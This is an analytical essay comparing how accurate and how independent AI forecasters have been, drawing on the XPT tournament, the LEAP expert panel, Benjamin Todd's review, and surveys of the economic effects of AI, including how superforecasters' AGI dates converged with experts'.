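Rosenberg and colleagues found substantial evidence that the two groups had different long-term expectations about AI. They suggest more tentatively that the groups also started from different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, and thought that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five such things and each has a 50% chance of going wrong, the probability of extinction is 3% on the skeptics' assumption and 97% on the concerned group's.

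The XPT superforecasters who saw recent AI progress as more hype made a similar assumption about timelines because, as McCluskey described it, AI had always seemed about 30 years away. McCluskey conceded that an industry rarely switches quickly from overstating its progress to understating it, but believed that the AI industry had.

Sharing evidence does not remove differences of this kind. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe (odds of 1 to 999) and another with 25% (1 to 3). Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten, which takes the first person to about 1% and the second to about 77%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has tripled in percentage points. The first person would need evidence 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is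 not to reach even the second person's starting point.

### Consequences for independence

The skeptics spent about 80 hours on the network's arguments, including reading recommended by its largest funder, and their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe rose by 0.02 percentage points. This is strong evidence that they did not just copy the network's views on risk. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because the before-and-after comparison was for catastrophe, and at least one XPT team had written that it might be wise to defer somewhat to Cotra and Metaculus on dates.

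Lasting disagreement doesn't show that the two groups had separate evidence, though. By the end of the study, they had heard each other's main arguments. If everyone had the same evidence, as in the example, and only their starting points differed, a reader could learn from all 22 forecasts only that the evidence multiplies the odds by ten. The gap between the groups would reflect starting assumptions that the reader might not share.

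People within each group may share those assumptions, which would make their errors correlated. If the error correlation within each group is 0.8, its 11 members count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and all 22 as about 2.4, even if the two groups' errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the total is about 3.7. Both correlations are guesses, and members of each group disagreed a lot among themselves. For example, both groups were split over whether explosive economic growth would be a sign of more danger or less. But some of the evidence came from sources that other forecasters also use. Xander's case for explosive growth relied on a model by Davidson, who also wrote one of Open Philanthropy's timeline reports.

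There is also no neutral way to combine the two groups' forecasts. The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. When a gap comes mainly from starting assumptions, readers have to judge which assumptions are better, and one of the few ways to do that is to check how accurate each side's past forecasts were.

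## How the forecasts of insiders and outsiders have scored

Nobody can score forecasts of when AGI will arrive yet, but participants in the 2022 XPT also made forecasts about the next few years, and some of those can now be checked. The tournament allows a fair comparison between experts and superforecasters because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. The experts also had stronger ties to the network than the superforecasters did.

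### Four AI questions from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Three of the questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

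| Actual outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

AI did better than forecasters expected on all four questions. One such result would not by itself show a mistake, since one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. The experts were closer each time, although they also thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely. Their figures may come from few people, since only nine AI experts answered the tournament's question about the date of advanced AI.

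The four results are also much weaker evidence than four separate tests would be, because they all came from AI models improving faster than people expected. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If a single surge in progress had to produce either all four outcomes or none, the probability of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The lower ratio is probably closer to the truth, since a model that is good at one mathematics test is usually good at the next.

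*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar mistake in an experiment from 2021 to 2023, in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the true scores fell "in the far right tail of their predicted distributions". MATH was one of the benchmarks and the dates overlap with the XPT, so the two results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

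### Equal accuracy over all subjects

The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are included. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

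Climate technology helps explain how the groups could end up with equal scores. Both were too optimistic about it, but the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

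On all six questions, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about climate technology. They may have a general habit of expecting new technology to arrive slowly, which works well across many subjects but failed on AI. If so, their median of 2060 for advanced AI, 14 years later than the experts', may reflect that habit more than any particular evidence about AI. Two technologies are too few to establish this explanation, but it fits the reasons that XPT teams gave, such as the long history of optimistic predictions about AI.

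Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

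So combining the forecasts was worthwhile even though their errors were correlated. But pooling the two groups' forecasts would not have made the AI forecasts accurate, because nearly everyone had made the same error.

The organisers had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. These track records therefore do not settle the argument between the skeptics and the concerned group. The result is only an indirect test of timelines, because the organisers compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, and the accuracy scores include questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Using only the AI questions would be more relevant but would leave very few questions to score.

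### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review covers a later period and more kinds of forecaster. Todd first checked the abilities he had projected for the end of 2026 in a March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He then added forecasts he had made since joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared them with other panelists' answers, and included some well-known predictions from elsewhere.

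| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
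| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were well above most other panelists', so the typical panelist was even further off. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders came closest, probably in part because they see new models before anyone else does. A reader who allowed six to 18 months for whatever company leaders promised within six would have done pretty well.

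The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 conference authors when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he thought AI might be much better at hard problems with known answers than at finding new ideas. Todd has several ties to the network and most of the conference authors have no known tie, but both underestimated how soon AI would solve such a problem.

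Those ties also matter when judging the review. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that first published the article he was revisiting. Many readers had accused him of believing company hype, and a finding that progress was faster than almost anyone expected supports his side. He also picked the questions after seeing the outcomes, so he could easily have favoured the most surprising ones.

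However, anyone can check the outcomes, and Todd acknowledges his errors. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he gave, and two were much too slow. He also reports that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth and employment so far. He says his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

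### Where insiders expected too much

Scores for 2025 alone are more mixed. Epoch AI compared the results with the median forecasts from AI Digest's survey, in which most respondents had short timelines.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
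| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

FrontierMath allows a rare comparison between this group and a broader one. Around the start of 2025, the survey's respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. On this benchmark, people with views typical of the network made much more accurate forecasts than a panel chosen to be broad.

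Luck may have helped the forecasters. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The news moved the median forecast from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

Several prominent members of the network did well. Cotra came third in the survey and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and each scored worst on a question where they overestimated progress. These three agreed to be named, so colleagues with worse results may be missing. Most of their competitors came from AI Digest's audience, so a high rank doesn't show that they would have beaten a group of outsiders.

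In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed her own answers. She had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but had expected revenue of only about $17 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. She suspected that the organisers had given participants too low a starting figure. Epoch AI explains that the starting figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and that the total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Information supplied by organisers can make hundreds of forecasters err in the same direction even if they never talk to each other. But the low starting figure explains only part of this error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

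The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress during 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. According to Todd, the figure was 70–90% by October 2026. Seven of the scenario's 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the project had to decide how much weight to give related predictions. Counting all 15 equally gave an average pace of 75%, while averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. The project preferred the category figures because it did not want one subject to dominate the result. The same concern about related predictions applies to the XPT's four AI questions.

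Some people overestimated progress by much more. *2025 in AI predictions* records a prediction that AI would score 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The best score was 37.2%. People tend to collect bold claims, so this example is weak evidence about typical forecasts. But whether "almost everyone underestimated AI" is true depends on which forecasts and which months a reviewer chooses.

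Nearly all the people who did this scoring have ties to the network. Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, and both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have received large grants from Open Philanthropy. They almost certainly could not have changed the published test scores, but they chose the questions. About half of the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research, which people in the network follow closely.

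### Why outsiders made the same mistake

The XPT's superforecasters had weaker ties to the network than the experts did, but they erred in the same direction as the experts on both AI and climate technology. If the two groups' errors were unrelated, and each group were equally likely to be too high or too low on any subject, this would happen a quarter of the time. Treating the six questions as separate subjects would reduce that chance to 1 in 64, but it would again count one surprise four times. The results are therefore modest evidence that the groups' errors are correlated.

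A more recent example supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP panelists' forecasts of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, who by then had become more optimistic about AI in general, and 3.4 hours among experts. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

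Forecasters can make similar mistakes without deferring to each other. Todd says that in early 2025, progress had been unusually fast for about a year, and he couldn't tell whether it would continue at that pace or return to the older, slower trend. He often chose a number halfway between the two, and those forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued. Anyone who looked at the same data and hedged in the same sensible way would also have been too low.

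His other mistake was to treat progress as adding points to a score, when it was closer to multiplying the score. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 12% after another two years, while doubling every six months gives 64%. Growth has to slow as a score approaches 100%, but that matters little at the start. Two forecasters who don't know each other will make the same error if they both draw a straight line through the same chart. The advice to follow trends is also limited, because the forecast depends on how the forecaster draws the trend.

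If this explanation is right, the problem was mostly shared evidence and habits of reasoning, so adding outsiders who read the same charts would not have helped much. New data did help. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### Independence and accuracy

A group can be accurate without being independent. Company leaders talk to each other, compete for the same investors and have similar reasons to be optimistic, but in Todd's review their forecasts came closest to what happened. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is about as independent of the network as a commentator on AI can be, and people in it tend to ignore him. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon solve major mathematical problems. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt turned out to be right.

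How much weight an outsider deserves depends on accuracy and independence together. Suppose the outsider's typical error (its standard deviation) is k times an insider's, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If neither is biased on average, the combination with the smallest error gives the outsider a weight of

(1 − ρk) / (1 + k² − 2ρk)

If the insider and the outsider are equally accurate, the outsider gets half the weight. An outsider whose typical error is twice the insider's gets 20% if their errors are uncorrelated, 12.5% if the correlation is 0.25, and nothing if it is 0.5. A less accurate outsider is therefore useful only if their errors differ enough from the insider's.

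The XPT results suggest that, on AI benchmarks, superforecasters were less accurate than experts and made similar mistakes. Both findings are reasons to give superforecasters' AI forecasts less weight than their good record in geopolitics would suggest, but neither is a reason to think the experts are more independent. Applying the formula with precise numbers would also be a mistake, because nobody knows k or ρ for dates decades away.

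These scores also come from a single period of rapid progress, so they can't separate forecasters who understood AI from those whose bias happened to fit the period. In such a period, everyone who expected rapid progress scores better, whether they had a good model, trusted a friend or wanted to sell something. If AI had stalled after 2022, the superforecasters would probably have scored well on the same four XPT questions.

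Short-range scores may also be weak evidence about timelines. In AI Digest's survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted AI benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who doubts that the tests measure what matters can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far away. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, whose main disagreement with Lifland is about how much benchmarks mean. Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades, and no benchmark score alone can show that he is wrong.

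### Questions that are still open

The XPT has 134 questions left to resolve, and the next large group comes due in 2030. Some of them concern AI's effects on the world, such as the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-range risks.

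Group averages also hide forecasters who may deserve more attention. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, although the median forecasts were low. The institute wants to identify the people who forecast such questions most accurately and see what they believe about other subjects. That could be more informative than comparing insiders with outsiders, if the questions cover more than one surge in progress.

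The most direct test of AI timelines in the XPT is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence about which group had the better timeline.

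## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026, in which superforecasters caught up

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters in a newer study by the same institute gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than experts did.

The newer study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three surveys. About once a month, panelists answer five or six forecasting questions, and the organisers plan to continue for at least three years. The same people answer some questions again, so LEAP can show whether individuals change their minds.

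### Who is on the panel

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

Murphy and colleagues listed people whom policymakers would probably consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, staff of leading AI companies and think tanks, and economists who study technology. They invited people from these lists and let invitees recommend others. The XPT's organisers had instead advertised for experts and chosen from the applicants.

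| | XPT (2022) | LEAP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80, of whom 32 specialised in AI | 339, all chosen for work related to AI |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 60 |
| Experts with ties to effective altruism | about 42% had attended a meetup | 28% by a broad definition, weighted down to 12% |
| Contact between participants | months of debate in teams | none while forecasting, but they can see the group's results afterwards |
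| Funders | Musk Foundation, Long-Term Future Fund | Open Philanthropy and another donor, Craig Falls |

The two percentages for effective altruism measure different things. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone who identified with the movement, who had ever had funding ties to it (or whose employer had), or whose work focused on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. That definition would include the Forecasting Research Institute's own staff. They made it broad to give an upper limit, so the drop from 42% to 28% probably understates how much weaker the LEAP experts' ties are.

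Only 14% of the people on the original lists had such ties, so people with ties were roughly twice as likely to take part as people without them. The organisers corrected for this by giving participants with ties less weight, and the results barely changed. That would be surprising if the experts with ties all expected faster progress than everyone else. In that case, cutting their share of the panel from 28% to 12% would move the panel's median from the 31st to the 43rd percentile of the other experts, ranked from fastest to slowest. However, the check covers only the first three surveys, and the AGI question came later.

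Other kinds of selection are harder to correct. Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the final lists took part. That is 7%, less than half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Of the 67 superforecasters invited, 60 took part. The policy group includes people from Epoch AI, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute, but also from Brookings, RAND and AI Now, a research institute that is critical of the AI industry. The panel overlaps with the network but is much broader.

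Panelists forecast separately, so they can't persuade one another to change a date. But they all get the same background information, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. For a question about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, the organisers supplied a starting figure of 2%. A later version of the source paper put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If the true share was near 4%, the whole panel started from a figure about half as large as it should have been.

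### What changed in nine months

In the summer of 2025, panelists forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist assigned a probability to each level, adding up to 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

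| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to moving 39 percentage points of probability up by one level. The gap between the two groups halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters most often thought level 7 was the most likely in 2025, and in 2026 they most often chose level 8, the level that experts also favoured.

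About 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If the changes roughly follow a normal curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9. With about 50 superforecasters and 210 experts, a rise of 0.39 among the superforecasters is very unlikely to be chance, so there is good evidence that they came to expect more from AI. The evidence that they moved further than the experts is weaker, because chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

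### The AGI question

The spring survey also had a question about AGI, in two parts. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens. AGI here means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
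- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median probability was 80% in both groups. If a majority does agree by 2100, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by those dates from 50% to about 40%. The experts' conditional estimates of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 likewise fall to 20% and 60%. Interpolating between these overall probabilities puts the experts' 50% date at about 2057, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the panel's AGI date. These figures are approximate, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

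A second complication is that the question is about what panelists will *say*. In titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticised a similar question from the first survey, which asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert answered 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to call it rapid if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. That person should answer

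0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute corrected the wording. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel who also comments on the EA Forum, said he had misread the question, and titotal suspects others did too.

The AGI question is simpler but has the same structure. A panelist who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050, and an 80% chance that most of the panel would recognise it by then if it existed, should answer 40%. If panelists think their colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI has arrived, their dates for AGI itself are earlier than the published ones. The format also gives panelists a reason to think about the group's opinion, a drawback in a survey whose value depends partly on independent answers. The institute defends such questions because they can eventually be scored, whereas people may never agree on whether AGI really exists.

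This structure allows a rough comparison with 2022, when XPT participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. For 2050, the superforecasters' probability rose from 20.5% for Bostrom's affirmation to slightly over 40% for the LEAP panel's verdict, while the experts' fell from 45.5% to about 40%. This suggests that the gap closed mainly because superforecasters raised their estimates, although the two questions have different judges and no more than 15 experts answered the one about Bostrom.

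### Questions on which superforecasters now expect faster progress

As late as December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. On several later questions, superforecasters predicted more progress than experts.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
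| AI beats superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 | |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 35% |

The experts' answers to the software question imply a much sharper slowdown than the superforecasters' answers do. At the start of the survey, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which requires the length to double about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts chose 2030, which implies that the doubling time would stretch to at least two and a half years after 2026. The superforecasters' answers of 3.5 hours and 2028 imply a doubling time of 10 to 20 months over the same stretch. People don't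 necessarily calculate like this when they answer two separate questions, but the experts here seem more inclined to expect a fast trend to slow down soon.

ForecastBench is weaker evidence that superforecasters changed their minds. It compares AI systems' forecasts with a score that superforecasters set in 2024. Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to descriptions of them as "bullish". Many of them had said that AI would beat the score early for reasons that had little to do with judgment. The human score is frozen, many questions are about weather, sports or financial data, and new systems get an attempt every two weeks, so one may eventually succeed by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in this argument, but it quotes panelists' own explanations. These show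 that a forecaster can expect AI to pass a benchmark early and still have modest expectations of AI in general.

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. Superforecasters and experts again gave similar answers. For example, both gave a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030.

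### The gap that remains

The superforecasters have caught up with a broad panel of experts, but not with the network. Their estimate of 2047 is close to the 2046 that the XPT's experts gave for advanced AI in 2022. Since then, the best-known forecasters in the network have moved to dates around 2030. Kokotajlo's median, for example, is November 2028 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

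Differences in definition don't explain this gap. Kokotajlo's target is harder than LEAP's, so all else equal his date should be later than the panel's, but it is about 20 years earlier. Panelists might need time to agree, which could explain a few of those years. Murphy and colleagues cite company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which are just as far from the panel's date.

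The gap between experts and superforecasters has therefore closed, but the date they agree on is still decades later than the network's dates. A reader could easily mistake their agreement for support for the network's dates.

### Why the superforecasters moved

A different mix of experts probably explains some of the convergence since 2022. The XPT's experts had closer ties to the network than LEAP's panel, which includes many economists and university researchers. That change should have brought the experts' dates closer to the superforecasters', even if no superforecaster had changed their mind. It could also be why the experts' probability for 2050 didn't rise between the two studies despite four years of rapid progress. But it can't explain the rise within LEAP, where the same 264 people answered twice.

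The most obvious explanation for that rise is that everyone saw AI improve. A pilot study reported by METR (2025) supports this. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development, and were also asked to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Under that assumption, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. The two groups can evidently draw similar conclusions from the same facts, at least when the facts are that clear, but shared arguments had hardly moved either side in the longer debates about extinction.

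Seeing progress does not by itself explain why the superforecasters caught up, because the public could use the same products and its expected level rose by only 0.07. The superforecasters may have paid more attention. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first surveys, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public, and superforecasters wrote longer explanations.

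Superforecasters may also have been correcting their own mistakes. They had underestimated AI by more than experts did in the XPT, and the institute published those scores in September 2025, between the two rounds. Soon after the panel's December survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33% on a hard programming benchmark, the level that the median expert had expected for 2030. Superforecasters moved further than experts, as we would expect if people raise their forecasts in proportion to how badly they missed.

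This is hard to separate from a plain response to progress, since the missed forecasts were themselves cases of progress that someone didn't expect. The institute has each panelist's answers from both years, so it could check whether those with the largest misses in 2025 changed their estimates most by 2026. If the connection is strong, superforecasters may keep revising their estimates as more of their forecasts fail. If it is weak, they were probably reacting to general news about AI, and their next revisions will depend on what that news is.

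The last possibility is that superforecasters moved toward the network's views because they read the same reports. In the XPT, teams cited Cotra, Karnofsky and Metaculus by name. The arguments that the institute highlights from LEAP are of a different kind. In the survey on risks, panelists who expected early government restrictions pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected later restrictions argued that companies' restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. Superforecasters also discussed how the ForecastBench test worked.

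These are public events and documents that anyone who follows AI would know about, and nothing in them suggests that panelists were copying the network's dates. But this is fairly weak evidence that they weren't, because the institute's summaries group the explanations by argument and seldom include where a panelist found an argument. Experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words of explanation in the first three surveys alone. Someone could search these explanations for the names of people, reports and websites, and check whether panelists who mention METR or Metaculus gave earlier dates. This would test influence more directly than any comparison of medians.

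If experts and superforecasters both revised their forecasts because of the same few benchmark results, their new agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The superforecasters' revision is still informative, because they had doubted rapid progress and found the results convincing.

### Economists, and what people disagree about

A second large study found similar agreement on the pace of progress. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Open Philanthropy paid for this study too. The questions took about eight hours to answer on average, far longer than a LEAP survey, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed them.

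Participants divided their probability among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The first column below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study.

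| | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly US growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups differ by only seven percentage points on the pace of progress, but individuals within each group differ far more. The middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability between about 17% and 60%. Whether someone is an economist or a superforecaster is therefore a poor guide to how fast they expect AI to improve, which is a reason not to treat each group's average as a separate source.

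The choice of scenarios may have made the groups look more optimistic than they are. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error that titotal described, argued that LEAP's similar slow scenario was already very ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. Forecasters who expected less progress than that still had to choose among the three scenarios. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, although XPT superforecasters had given only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Three years of progress must explain some of the difference, but presenting "rapid" as one of three options probably explains some of it too.

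Karger and colleagues also examined why people's economic forecasts differ. Two people can disagree about future growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what advanced AI would do to the economy. For example, suppose Ann and Bob both expect 4% growth if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but Ann gives rapid progress a 40% chance and Bob 10%. Their forecasts are 2.8% and 2.2%, and they differ only because Ann and Bob disagree about the pace of AI. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but Ann expects rapid progress to bring 10% growth and Bob 3%. Their forecasts are then about 3.1% and 2.1%, and the difference comes entirely from their disagreement about AI's economic effects.

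Karger and colleagues split the variance in experts' long-run forecasts this way and found that the second kind of disagreement, about AI's effects, was larger. This fits the 2023 debate, in which skeptics and people concerned about AI risk agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. However, the scenarios describe only 2030. Of two people who choose "moderate", one might expect AGI in 2033 and the other in 2070, and their different growth forecasts for 2050 would then count as a disagreement about effects. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the next few years than about when AGI will arrive.

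The definition of the event also matters, because the growth forecasts fall far short of Cotra's threshold of 20–30% a year for transformative AI. Even in the rapid scenario, the median AI expert expected American growth of 5.3%, and the median economist expected 3.5%, about the same as in some decades of the twentieth century. A few participants expected growth above 10%, but most of the panel's experts would give a far later date for transformative AI in Cotra's sense than for AGI, or would say that it will never come.
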